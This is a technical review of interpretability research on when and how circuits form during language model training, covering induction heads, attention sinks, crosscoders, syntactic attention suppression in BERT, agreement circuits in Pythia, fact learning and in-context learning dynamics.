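Many heads in a finished model put most of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever that token is, a pattern called an attention sink. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* compares the spread of attention sinks with the formation of induction heads in three models of similar size: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token. A head counts as an induction head if its attention to the correct position is at least 50 times its average attention elsewhere, and as a sink if its attention to the first token is at least 30 times its average attention elsewhere.

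| First checkpoint with | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three induction heads | 6 billion tokens | 23 billion | 20 billion (earliest available) |
| A tenth of heads as sinks | 6 billion | 264 billion | 41 billion |
| Half of heads as sinks | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |
| End of training | 300 billion | 3,048 billion | 5,117 billion |

In all three models, induction and previous-token circuits form within the first 0.3 to 2.1% of training. These percentages depend as much on the length of the training run as on the circuit. OLMo's 0.3% is about 10 billion tokens, which is more text than Pythia's 2.1%.

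OLMo needed 11 times as many tokens to turn half of its heads into sinks as it needed to form three induction heads, and OLMoE needed 21 times as many. The study concludes that these are two separate transitions, but three heads and half of all heads are very different thresholds. In OLMoE, 3.5% of heads were already sinks at the first available checkpoint, and in Pythia the two patterns appear at the same checkpoint. The data support the weaker claim that sinks keep spreading long after induction is in place. In OLMo, the share of heads that are sinks rose from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion tokens, but there is no checkpoint in between, so we can't tell how suddenly it rose.

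In all three models, the first sinks appeared in the middle layers, no head in the first two layers became a sink at any checkpoint, and every head that became a sink remained one.

Induction heads were less permanent. Of all the heads in either the first set to pass the test or the final set, only about a third were in both. Whether the heads that dropped out still mattered depended on what they became. In Pythia, three early induction heads became attention sinks. Removing them soon after they formed lowered accuracy at completing repeated random pairs by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them at the end of training made no real difference. In OLMoE, one of the strongest early induction heads became a duplicate-token head. By the usual test it had completely lost its induction behaviour, yet removing it at the end still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, when the model's total accuracy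 on this artificial test was only 4–5%.

This is probably because finding the earlier copy of a token is a step in one route to induction. A test for only the final attention pattern will miss heads that do this preparatory work. However, each model comes from a single training run, and only OLMoE had heads of this second kind.

### What a final stage of training can change

Developers often end pretraining with an anneal, a short stage in which they lower the learning rate and switch to selected data. OLMo-2-1B's training included this change of data, unlike Pythia's. Li and Subramani compared eight OLMo-2-1B checkpoints from the main stage of about 4 trillion tokens with two taken after different anneals of about 51 billion tokens each.

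The reuse of components across examples peaked within the first 32 billion tokens (see the opening section). At that point, components found in the circuits of at least 95% of examples made up 44–67% of an example's circuit on average, depending on the task. Most of the drop in this share came between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training stage, the share was 19–26% on IOI and lower on the other tasks.

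Early in training, the model could not do most of the tasks, and a few general-purpose components may have dominated every output, so the early figures are not good evidence of well-formed circuits.

After the anneals, reuse rose to 30–33% on multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects and fell to 7% on IOI. Accuracy on the colour questions rose from 38% to as much as 98%. Li and Subramani also compared how much accuracy the model lost without its IOI circuit and without a random set of components of the same size. For this test, they used the top 30% of components instead of the top 10%. Losing the circuit lowered accuracy more, and the difference was 50–70% of normal accuracy from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main stage. After the anneals, it was 9–13%.

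This limits Tigges and colleagues' conclusion that circuit analyses should still apply after further training. An anneal of little more than 1% of the tokens made a circuit far less necessary. Because the data and the learning rate changed together, the comparison cannot show which was responsible.

### How a crosscoder follows one feature

A head keeps its place in the network, but the direction that stands for a feature can drift between checkpoints. Crosscoders deal with this by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints. Researchers run the same text through T checkpoints and collect the activations h₁ to h_T for each token. In a common design, an encoder combines them into a single list of feature strengths:

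z = ReLU(Σ_t E_t h_t + b)

The function ReLU sets negative values to zero. A separate decoder for each checkpoint then rebuilds that checkpoint's activations from the shared list:

ĥ_t = D_t z + c_t

Training minimises the total reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero:

Σ_t ‖h_t − ĥ_t‖² + λ Σ_i z_i Σ_t ‖d_{t,i}‖

Here d_{t,i} is the direction of feature i at checkpoint t. The feature has one strength for each token, shared across checkpoints, but a different direction at every checkpoint. The length of the direction at a checkpoint indicates how much of the feature is present there. If the lengths for the France feature at five checkpoints were 0, 0, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0, the feature would have begun to form between the second checkpoint and the third. The angle between successive directions shows how far the feature has rotated.

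This design affects estimates of when features form in two ways. Because the checkpoints share a feature's strength, the feature has to respond to the same tokens in every checkpoint where it is present. If a direction first responds to one word and later to a whole class of words, the crosscoder will tend to record two features, one fading and one growing. The penalty also pushes faint directions towards zero, so a feature may appear to form later than it did.

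Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used crosscoders to track features across pretraining snapshots. They found that most features begin to form around one particular point in training, and that more complex patterns emerge later. They also estimated how much individual features contribute to task performance, and from this report a causal link between feature growth and improvements in performance.

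Ge and colleagues interpret the timing as two stages, a statistical learning phase followed by a feature learning phase. A new model can lower its loss a great deal just by learning how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Angeles" after "Los", without representing what the passage is about. Once these statistics offer little further improvement, the model has to use more of the context, and features like the one for France become useful. The evidence for this account is that the feature timings fit earlier findings that transformers learn in two stages. This evidence is observational, and a stronger test would change the simple statistics of the training text and check whether the features start to form at a different time.

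*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) also reports that features in two small Pythia models appear, disappear and reorganise about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. By the end of that period, about 50 long-lived features, around which the rest of the representation is organised, are largely fixed. The first 1% of Pythia's training ends at 3 billion tokens, during the period when the heads for IOI and Greater-Than appear.

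Features continue to change after that. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) fits crosscoders to two or three checkpoints at once and measures each feature's effect on a task at each checkpoint. One Pythia feature responds to the word piece "-ans", as in "vans". Of its total effect, 53% was at the 1-billion-token checkpoint, 33% at 4 billion and 15% at 286 billion. Later features respond to more abstract groups, such as nouns derived from verbs. The shift towards these continued after accuracy had levelled off, so a test of accuracy would not have detected it.

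Replacing the real activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions mostly raised the loss by less than 0.2, but by about 0.35 when the checkpoints were far apart in training. A rise of 0.35 means the probability of the right token typically falls by 30%. The dictionary is thus least complete for distant checkpoints.

### Readable without being causal

A feature that a probe can read may have no effect on the answer, as the opening section explained. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, followed that gap through training, using six Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, eight checkpoints of each, and four families of controlled tasks. At every checkpoint, Xun measured how well a linear probe could read the right answer from the residual stream, and how well the model's own output separated right answers from wrong ones. The third measurement was causal. Xun added the probe's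 direction w to the activations,

h → h + λw

and compared the change in the answer's score with the changes that random directions of the same length produced.

In every model, the probes scored at least 0.99 from the first checkpoint, step 1,000, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' own answers improved slowly. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the same kind of score rose from 0.52 at step 1,000 to 0.91 at the end. Steering along the probe's direction did almost nothing. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, its effect was within two standard deviations of the effect of random directions. Four of the five exceptions were at steps 1,000 and 2,000, and in those four, steering towards the right answer made the answer worse.

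Probes could read the directions, but steering along them had no detectable effect in any of the six models at the last checkpoint. The runs therefore do not show the second step in the paper's subtitle, which says that representations become readable before they become causal. Xun also reports that the steering effect stayed below 0.11% of the activity along the probe's direction, but this percentage has no clear meaning because it divides a change in logits by the size of an activation. The earliest checkpoint was step 1,000, so the study does not show whether a probe could have read the same answers from an untrained network, where the identity of the input tokens might have been enough.

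Early representations can still influence the model's output. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the entire residual stream at the second "John" in several layers of the 160-million-parameter model, LD changed by about 0.95 at step 2,000. A probe finds a direction that separates the answers, but later layers may not use that direction. A probe could therefore be useful for monitoring training even if its direction is a poor target for influencing it.

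### Another seed, another set of heads

Nearly all these dates come from one run per model, so some may be specific to a particular random seed. Researchers can check this with PolyPythias, a collection of fifty pretraining runs that van der Wal and colleagues published in 2025. Dahiya and Blondin used nine of its 160-million-parameter runs, which differed in seed, data order or initial parameters. Accuracy on IOI fell below chance in all nine, to an average of 27.7% at the lowest point.

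The timing and the heads involved varied more. The lowest point came at step 2,000 in the official model and at step 2,850 in a separate run of the same architecture. Part of that gap may be due to checkpoint spacing, which was 1,000 steps in the official model and 50 in the separate run. The selection procedure found 21 harmful copying heads in the official model and 12 in the separate run. In the two GPT-2 runs, different heads ended up suppressing the repeated name, but in both the suppression came after the harmful stage.

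The order of events thus seems to repeat across seeds, but in different heads. Anyone who wants to intervene on a head during training therefore has to identify it by its behaviour during the run, rather than choose it in advance. It is unknown how far this holds for larger models, because the comparison across nine runs used only models with 160 million parameters.

Faulty checkpoint files can also mislead researchers about when a circuit forms. Xun found that one widely copied set of Pythia-2.8B checkpoints contained identical weights under different step labels, and an independent report described files that were the same from step 0 to step 6,300. A researcher who relied on them would wrongly conclude that the model did not change during the first 13 billion tokens. Comparing a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each file reveals the duplicates.

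### From looking back to forecasting

If internal changes reliably came before changes in behaviour, a developer could act before an unwanted ability appeared. But nearly all the evidence for such early warnings is retrospective.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* proposes the participation ratio of a head's output as an early signal. The calculation starts from the head's output on 2,000 artificial sequences and finds the strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on of the independent directions in it. With pᵢ as the share of σᵢ² in the total,

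PR = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

A head that always writes along one direction has a PR of 1, and one that spreads its output evenly over ten directions has a PR of 10. In Pythia 1B, the PR of the strongest induction head jumped from 2.6 at 0.13 billion tokens to 27 at 0.54 billion. Its attention first passed the test for an induction head at the 6.3-billion-token checkpoint.

The checkpoints show only that the PR rose at some point between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, and that the head passed the test at some point between 1.07 and 6.3 billion. The true lead could therefore be anything from twofold to nearly fiftyfold, though the study counts it as twelvefold.

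More importantly, the study chose ten heads that were induction heads at the end of training and traced their history, which nobody can do in the middle of a run. PR also rises in heads that become sinks, and ranking heads by PR puts many of these sinks ahead of the induction heads. A high PR suggests that a head is specialising, but not what it will do. Dahiya and Blondin also identified their suppressing head in the finished model, which limits its use as a warning sign in the same way.

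A prospective test would have to specify, before the run starts, which quantity to measure, on which heads, what value triggers a prediction, which ability should then appear, and within how many tokens. The rule would have to cover every head and count false alarms as well as successes. The test would also need new runs not used to choose the threshold, with checkpoints close enough together to tell which change came first. Xun's study shows the value of committing in advance. It set its rules for deciding whether the onset of control shifts with model size or training time beforehand, and the results on both questions were indeterminate.

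The forecast would also have to outperform simpler ones. Batch size and context length already give a good estimate of when induction heads will form, without looking inside the model. An internal signal is worth measuring only if it predicts what such a formula misses, for instance that the heads will form late with one seed. The tests should also include runs in which the mechanism never forms. For induction heads, these could be runs on text with very few repeated pairs, where a useful signal should not predict that the heads will form. The same standard applies to measures of the whole network, such as the local learning coefficient, which estimates how tightly low loss constrains the parameters.

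Even a successful test of this kind would only cover a mechanism that researchers already know how to recognise. If nobody had yet seen an ability in a finished model, researchers would not know which attention heads to trace and could not calibrate a threshold for it.

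## Holding back a syntactic mechanism during training

Saved checkpoints alone cannot show whether an ability would have appeared without the mechanism that preceded it. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023; presented at ICLR 2024) tested this for attention heads that follow grammar, by training models in which those heads could not form. It was an early demonstration that researchers can suppress or promote a specific mechanism while a language model trains, and it required only one extra term in the loss.

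### Attention that follows grammar

The model was BERT-Base, a 12-layer transformer trained as a masked language model. Training hides 15% of the tokens in a passage, and the model predicts them from the text on both sides. If the verb in "The old dog chased cats" is hidden, BERT can use both "dog" and "cats" to predict it. GPT and Pythia models are decoders, so they cannot attend to later tokens.

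A dependency parse describes a sentence by linking each word to the word it modifies or completes, called its parent. Here the parent of "the" and "old" is "dog", and the parent of "dog" and "cats" is "chased". Some of BERT's heads specialise in one type of link, for example by attending from verbs to their objects. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. They score it in three steps:

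1. For each head and each word, they find the other word with the strongest attention to or from it. That is the head's guess at the parent.
2. For each type of link, they keep the head whose guesses are most often right.
3. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words for which the chosen heads find the right parent.

If the heads found three of the four parents in the example, the UAS would be 75%. Even a simple method can get a respectable score, since many words stand right next to their parents. *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)* (2021) notes that in earlier studies, trees read off attention only marginally beat simple baselines. Like a probe's accuracy, the score also doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

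The researchers measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence ending in "himself". The model is right when it scores the acceptable sentence higher, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

In ordinary training, BERT's loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. UAS jumped at the start of this drop and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy rose sharply a little later, while the loss was still falling. The order was the same with all three random seeds, which suggests that grammatical ability depends on the syntactic structure. But across 25 finished BERT models that differed only in their seed, those with higher UAS were no better at BLiMP. Because these results suggested different conclusions, Chen and colleagues intervened in training.

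### The extra loss term

They added a term that depends on the attention between grammatically linked words:

L = L_MLM + λ Σ γ(i, j), summed over all linked pairs of words i and j

γ(i, j) = max α(i → j) + max α(j → i)

L_MLM is the ordinary loss on the hidden tokens, and α is an attention weight. Each maximum runs over every head in every layer. A positive λ penalizes attention along grammatical links, which suppresses the structure, while a negative λ rewards it. The researchers set λ to 0.001 for suppression. Even at this small value, a passage with 400 links that each scored 1 would incur a penalty of 0.4, compared with a prediction loss of around 2.

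Because of the maxima, the penalty always applies to whichever head attends most strongly along a link. If that head's attention drops below another's, the penalty applies to the other head instead, so shifting the same function to a different head doesn't avoid it.

The researchers trained each version with three seeds. Each step covered 256 passages of 512 tokens, so 100,000 steps amount to about 13 billion tokens.

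| Syntactic attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 | BLiMP at 100,000 | BLiMP at 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74% | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67% | 62% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps, then released | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75% | 76% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74% | 77% |

Permanent suppression removed both the jump in UAS and the later sharp rise in BLiMP accuracy. At 100,000 steps, the suppressed models typically gave a hidden token about 22% less probability than ordinary models did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. The BLiMP evidence is weaker than that wording implies, because the accuracy gap at both checkpoints is a little under twice its standard error. The suppressed models also stayed above chance, so they had some other way of judging many of the sentences.

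Promotion made the structure appear earlier and lowered the loss early on, but did lasting harm. The average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks that models are fine-tuned for, was 0.59 at 100,000 steps, compared with 0.74 for ordinary models. BLiMP accuracy hardly changed. This fits the comparison of 25 seeds. A model may need some syntactic attention to learn the grammar but may gain nothing from having more.

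### Why a short delay could help

The suppressed models had their own sudden drop in loss at about 6,000 steps, and for a while they outperformed the ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues infer that these models had found an alternative strategy, which syntactic attention normally displaces. To identify it, they had the models predict one hidden token in text fragments of various lengths. The suppressed models improved first on the longest fragments and only later on shorter ones. Their attention also depended less on how close a word was. The researchers therefore think the alternative strategy uses the content of the whole passage, much as a reader might guess a missing word from the topic without parsing the sentence.

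Whether a model could still acquire the syntactic structure depended on when the researchers set λ back to zero:

- Models released at 3,000 steps, before the alternative strategy took off, developed the structure sooner and more sharply than ordinary models.
- Release at around 6,000 steps, in the middle of the change, gave the worst models on every measure.
- After a much later release, the jump in UAS never came, although the damage to the model was smaller than with release at 6,000 steps.

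The pattern was similar when the researchers tested every model exactly 50,000 steps after its release, so a lack of training time alone does not explain the late-released models' results.

The proposed explanation for the benefit of a short delay is based on simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules first and then keep relying on them. Attention to grammatical neighbours is a simple rule. If it is unavailable for the first few thousand steps, the model learns to use wider context, and the features it builds may help it acquire syntax afterwards.

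This explanation is plausible, but the benefit is small. Brief suppression lowered the loss by 0.02 at 100,000 steps, and the researchers had chosen to end suppression at 3,000 steps because that gave the best result on that same loss. The advantage was gone by 300,000 steps. The delay sped up training somewhat, but there is no good evidence that it improved the final model.

### Does the penalty isolate one mechanism?

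Grammatically linked words tend to be close together, so a head that attends to the previous word for reasons unrelated to grammar will often attend to a linked word and be penalised too. The weaker preference for nearby words in the suppressed models could be part of an alternative strategy, as Chen and colleagues propose, or a direct effect of the penalty. A control that penalised attention between unlinked words at the same distances would help distinguish these explanations.

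When Chen and colleagues changed the timing of the jump in UAS, the sharp rise in BLiMP moved with it and always came second. This is good evidence that grammatical ability depends on something the penalty controls, but it doesn't show that the attention pattern itself is responsible. Chen and colleagues accept that the penalty may have changed a closely related structure entangled with that pattern.

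Other work gives reasons to distinguish a head's attention pattern from the mechanism behind the model's behaviour. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that in some of its 180 two- and three-layer models, ablating heads with hierarchical attention patterns made the models' behaviour *more* hierarchical.

Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested four heads in the smallest GPT-2 that attend from verbs to their subjects. After "The woman by the window is", the model should prefer "amused" to "dusty". Timkey and Linzen forced all four heads to attend only to "window". On a scale where 1 means the model treats "woman" as the subject and 0 means it treats "window" that way, the average over 46 such sentences fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly got the subject right. On this measure, redirecting the four heads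 had no reliably larger effect than redirecting four random ones, though a measure based on all possible next words did show a difference.

Timkey and Linzen offer two explanations: the information may also travel by other routes, or the heads may be left over from earlier in training, when they mattered. They could not check the second explanation because GPT-2's intermediate checkpoints, unlike Pythia's, are not public.

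### How an agreement circuit develops in Pythia

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia 1B and ten runs of Pythia 410M with different seeds. Their main test used pairs such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". A model got credit for a pair only if it favoured a singular verb after the first phrase and a plural verb after the second.

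Up to step 512, every model preferred singular verbs whatever the subject, and scored under 2%. By step 2,000, or about 4 billion tokens, the median accuracy of the ten smaller models was 96.9%, and Pythia 1B reached 99.0%. By the end of training, the median had fallen to 91.7% and Pythia 1B's accuracy to 94.8%.

To see what produced this behaviour, the researchers measured the agreement gap G, the average of log(p(right verb) / p(wrong verb)). They then intervened on a set of components in two ways:

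necessity = (G − G_ablated) / G

sufficiency = (G − G_swapped) / (G − G_other)

G_ablated is the gap with the components' activity averaged out, and G_swapped is the gap with their activity patched in from the other sentence of the pair. G_other is the gap when the model reads that other sentence but the researchers still count the original verb as right, so it is negative. In the finished Pythia 1B, G is 3.48 and G_other is −3.48. Swapping the circuit the researchers eventually identified gave a G_swapped of −2.29, so the circuit's sufficiency is 5.77 / 6.96, or 83%.

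At each checkpoint, they ranked the MLP neurons at the subject and counted how many of the top neurons were needed to reach 50% on both measures. They also scored each attention head by the lower of its two values. The table shows the results for Pythia 1B, with heads labelled by layer and number.

| Step | Tokens (billions) | Subject neurons needed | Head 15.7 | Head 15.2 | Head 13.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
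| 2,000 | 4 | 555 | 49% | 31% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 83 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 17 | 42 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 38 | 21 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 143,000 | 300 | 31 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

So the circuit shrank and changed its main head after the model had mastered the task. Many neurons stayed important but began to work through head 13.7 instead of head 15.7. The neuron counts are estimates interpolated between powers of two, so the difference between 21 and 31 means little, but the fall from 555 is clearly real.

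The smaller models mostly showed the same pattern. In the eight runs without loss spikes, the number of neurons fell from 345–766 at step 2,000 to 6–58 at the end of training. In the other two, the number rose again when the loss spiked, and almost all the neurons were replaced by different ones. The leading head changed in six of the ten runs. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes a similar concentration for a different ability. At step 2,000, two heads in a Pythia model helped tell apart the senses of ambiguous words, but by the end of training one of them did nearly all of this.

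For the finished Pythia 1B, Yao and colleagues reduced the main route to 18 neurons and one head:

1. Ten neurons at the subject respond to plural nouns and stay near zero for singular ones.
2. Head 13.7 carries the number to the position where the model predicts the verb. Nearly all of its effect runs along a single direction in its 256-dimensional output.
3. Eight neurons there adjust the verb. Three favour the right form, and five push against it.

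Averaging out this circuit removes 78% of the agreement gap. The circuit works about as well on sentences from Wikipedia, but its sufficiency drops to 42% when an adverb such as "often" comes before the verb. The researchers selected some of the neurons by hand and left out the first MLP layer, which probably builds the number feature.

### From BERT to decoders

Aoyama and Wilcox tested most directly whether the suppression result carries over, by applying nearly the same penalty while training two-layer GPT-2 decoders on 10 billion tokens. Without the penalty, UAS rose abruptly between 16 and 64 million tokens. With λ at 0.001, it rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, and with λ at 0.01, it hardly rose at all. Stronger penalties gave lower BLiMP accuracy. They also used repeated random tokens to penalise the copying pattern of induction heads. Prefix-matching scores stayed near zero,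 and the models gained less from earlier context.

The method therefore works in decoders, at least very small ones, but its effects were again broad. Aoyama and Wilcox studied how well a model's predictions match human reading times, and the syntactic penalty tended to improve that match. They checked that each penalty suppressed its own target, but did not report whether the syntactic penalty also weakened induction heads.

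The Pythia circuit suggests that the penalty may miss the main connection a decoder uses for subject-verb agreement. In BERT, the hidden verb has its own position, which can attend directly to the subject, and the penalty covers that link. A decoder has to choose the verb before reading it. After "The guard near the doctors", Pythia's heads carry the grammatical number from "guard" to "doctors". The parsing software used in both suppression studies normally links both nouns to "near" rather than to each other, so the penalty would not affect the direct connection. By the end of training, head 13.7 also reads from "near", a link that the penalty does cover, but this contributes only about half as much as the direct connection. The small decoders' lower BLiMP scores may therefore reflect damage elsewhere, or these models, which have only two layers, may handle agreement differently from Pythia.

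Yao and colleagues did not intervene in training, but their results show how easily a developer could target the wrong component. Pythia 1B had already reached 99% accuracy when head 13.7, which looks like the obvious target in the finished model, was still contributing almost nothing. Suppressing that head from the start would probably not have prevented agreement. Penalizing the number feature itself, wherever it appears in the model, would at least not require knowing in advance which head will carry it.

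## Data mix and data order: facts, in-context learning and formal languages first

Changing the training data doesn't require a developer to choose a target inside the model, as a penalty on attention does. The developer can show some examples more often or earlier and let training build whatever circuits then lower the loss. However, a better score alone won't show which circuits changed.

### The plateau before the first facts

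In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. A biography gave the attributes in random order, one per sentence, as in "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in Statistics". They wrote 25 phrasings for each attribute and, for each person, kept five of them out of training. A model that completes those five correctly must have learned the fact, not just memorized the wording of a training sentence.

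The name and the kind of attribute always come before the answer, so the loss on the answer measures recall. A model that knows nothing about individuals can still learn how common each answer is. With 200 equally common universities, its best possible loss is log 200, or about 5.3.

The standard model had eight layers and 44 million parameters, not counting embeddings. It trained for 16,000 steps on 64,000 people, or about 32 biographies per person. Its loss quickly fell to the no-knowledge level, plateaued, and then fell again as the model began to connect people with their attributes. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

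Earlier research on recall in language models suggests what has to form during the plateau:

1. Early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token.
2. MLPs at that token look up what the model has stored about the person and write it into the residual stream.
3. A later head attends from the position before the answer to the name, and fetches the attribute that the sentence asks for.

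Until the third step works, the gradients from a wrong answer mostly reach irrelevant words instead of the name, so the MLPs get little information about what to store.

To test this, Zucchet and colleagues trained a reference model, then trained a second model from the same initial parameters, replacing its attention patterns throughout training with those of one checkpoint of the reference model. Patterns from later in the plateau made learning faster, and patterns from after it removed the plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage the reference model attends mainly to words such as "degree", which indicate the kind of answer but not which person it is about.

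A simpler explanation, that a model must read several biographies of the same person before it can tell a fact from a coincidence, can account for at most part of the plateau. It fits the almost proportional growth, but the models with transplanted attention had no plateau even though they saw each person no more often. There is weaker evidence that what is missing is specifically the third step. Attention from the answer position to the name rises during the plateau, but this is only a correlation. A recurrent model, which has no attention heads, also goes through a plateau, so other architectures must have their own version of the problem.

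### Meeting some people first

If the recall circuit works for anyone once it exists, a model could build it on a few people whom it meets often. Zucchet and colleagues varied how unequal the frequencies were, giving the person at rank i a probability proportional to

1 / i^α

At α = 0 everyone is equally common, while at α = 0.7 the most common person appears about 126 times as often as the thousandth most common. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the population size. Higher values of α lengthened it again, probably because the model overfitted to the most common people.

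When some people appear in the data more often than others, the model learns the rare ones slowly after the plateau. A schedule can avoid much of this slowdown by starting with a subset of the population and then switching to everyone in equal proportion. With 128,000 people, the best such schedule reached an accuracy of 94.92%.

The researchers also tested whether training on fewer people throughout would work as well. A model trained on 83,000 people recalled 97.72% of their attributes, equivalent to 63.26% for the full 128,000. The schedule reached 94.92%, so it did more than shrink the population. This comparison does not measure the schedule's gain over ordinary training on all 128,000 people. Most of these experiments used one seed per setting.

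Zucchet and colleagues measured the schedule's benefit only through loss and accuracy. They examined the models' internals in a related experiment, which trained on eight groups of people one after another. Useful attention patterns formed early in that run, and later groups became easier to learn. The schedule therefore probably works by building the recall circuit sooner, but nobody has traced the circuit in the scheduled runs.

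### What new facts do to old ones

Fine-tuning on new people damaged the model's knowledge of the old ones. Most of the damage came within the first few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new people, and it was worse when there were more new people. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data helped the model recover later but did not prevent the initial drop.

One cause is that as soon as a model learns its first facts, it becomes overconfident about people absent from its training data. It gives wrong answers about them with more confidence than the overall frequencies of those answers justify, though with less than it has about people in the data. Fine-tuning has to undo this overconfidence before it can add much knowledge.

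The damage seems to be in the MLPs. Attention patterns stayed very stable during fine-tuning, so the recall circuit's routing seems to survive. Zucchet and colleagues also trained a small network without attention to associate random keys with values, and it too forgot old pairs quickly when it learned new ones. This is good evidence that stored associations can fail this way by themselves, but the researchers did not directly test whether the damage is in the MLPs, for instance by restoring the old MLPs in a fine-tuned language model.

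Fine-tuning was much safer on people who had already appeared in the model's training data. In one run, fine-tuning on 120,000 rarely mentioned people raised the model's accuracy on their attributes from about 50% to nearly 70%, without a comparable collapse.

### Answers from the context or from the weights

The biographies never contain the answer before the model has to give it, but ordinary text often does. The model can then either copy the answer from the context (in-context learning) or recall it from its parameters (in-weights learning). Here, in-context learning means using a pairing shown earlier in the same sequence, which is narrower than the ability Olsson and colleagues measured by the fall in loss.

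Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found several properties of the data that favour either in-context learning or memory. Their models saw eight images of handwritten characters with numerical labels, then had to label a ninth. Each character kept its label throughout training, so both strategies could work. To see which a model used, they tested it on new characters with arbitrary labels, which it could label only by using the context, and on familiar characters missing from the context, which it could label only from memory.

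The most important property was burstiness, the tendency of an item to appear several times close together, as a name does in a news story. In a bursty sequence, the character to be labelled had already appeared three times. More bursty sequences produced more in-context learning and less in-weights learning. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. Giving a character several possible labels, but only one within any given sequence, also favoured in-context learning, and so did more variation in how people drew the character.

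Most models had one ability or the other. Models had both when character frequencies followed a power law with an exponent of about 1, similar to word frequencies in natural languages. They then stored the common characters in their weights, while the many rare ones kept the context useful. Chan and colleagues studied only behaviour and did not look for the circuits responsible.

They also stopped training after 500,000 steps, whereas Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) continued for up to 50 million in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. In-context learning rose, peaked and then faded, while the training loss kept falling. Every sequence was bursty, so the context always held the answer and in-context learning would still have worked. It lasted no better in deeper models. More characters or a moderately skewed distribution delayed the decline, and a penalty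 on large parameters prevented it for as long as the researchers trained. The penalty helped when they applied it to the MLPs but not when they applied it only to attention, which suggested that information memorized in the MLPs was displacing the in-context strategy.

### How the two strategies share a circuit

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the fading in a model small enough to take apart: two layers of attention and no MLPs. Each sequence had two labelled characters and a third to label. Suppose that during training character X always has the label 24 and Y always has 25. The tests then look like this, with Z as some other character:

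| Test | Context | Character to label | What the answer shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context only | X 0, Y 1 | X | 0 requires reading the pairing in the context |
| Weights only | Z 30, Y 25 | X | 24 requires pure memory |
| Weights, with the label in view | Z 24, Y 25 | X | 24 requires memory, but the model can find the label in the context |
| Flipped | X 25, Y 24 | X | 25 means the context wins, 24 means memory wins |

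The model's final strategy was a hybrid. It had stored which label belongs to X, and used this to find that label in the context and copy it. It was 98.7% accurate when the right label was in the context, but barely better than chance when it had to rely on its weights alone.

Both strategies use the same second-layer heads to copy a label, but they differ in the first layer. While the first-layer heads attend to the previous token, the model has an ordinary induction circuit and uses the label paired with the character in the context. Once they switch to attending to their own position, the second layer picks out the label that the weights associate with the character. The researchers confirmed this by combining the finished second layer with first layers from earlier checkpoints. For checkpoints taken after the second layer had first formed, the combined model behaved almost exactly as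 the original had at that point in training. When the researchers froze the first layer, the model's behaviour stopped changing.

Sharing parts with the hybrid strategy also explains why in-context learning appears at all, even though it later fades. On data that could be solved only from the context, the model made little progress for a long time. It learned quickly when Singh and colleagues gave it the finished second layer from the ordinary run. A second layer from a model trained only on data where in-context learning was no help also sped up learning, but only if it was taken between about 10 and 32 million sequences into training. Once the hybrid strategy had fully formed, in-context learning no longer emerged on the ordinary data.

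The researchers extended the toy model of induction heads described earlier to cover both strategies. With single numbers in place of their vectors, the loss is

L = [(1 − abc)² + μ] × (1 − dbc)² + αa²d²

Here b and c are the shared second-layer parts, a is the first-layer part for in-context learning, and d is the one for the hybrid. The last term penalises having both a and d. The loss is μ if a, b and c reach 1 and d is 0, but it is 0 if b, c and d reach 1 and a is 0, so training must end with the hybrid when μ is above zero. In the full version, d is a longer vector than a and takes longer to learn, so a rises first, helps b and c grow, and later falls back to zero.

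The equation also suggests that setting μ to zero would preserve in-context learning, because the faster strategy would then be as good as the slower one. Singh and colleagues reasoned that having to match two different drawings of a character puts in-context learning at a disadvantage. When they changed the data so that the context contained an identical drawing, in-context learning persisted. It also showed no decline in a 12-layer model, although the comparison run had not completely lost the ability either. Here, an analysis of the model's internals led unusually directly to a change in the data that controls which mechanism survives.

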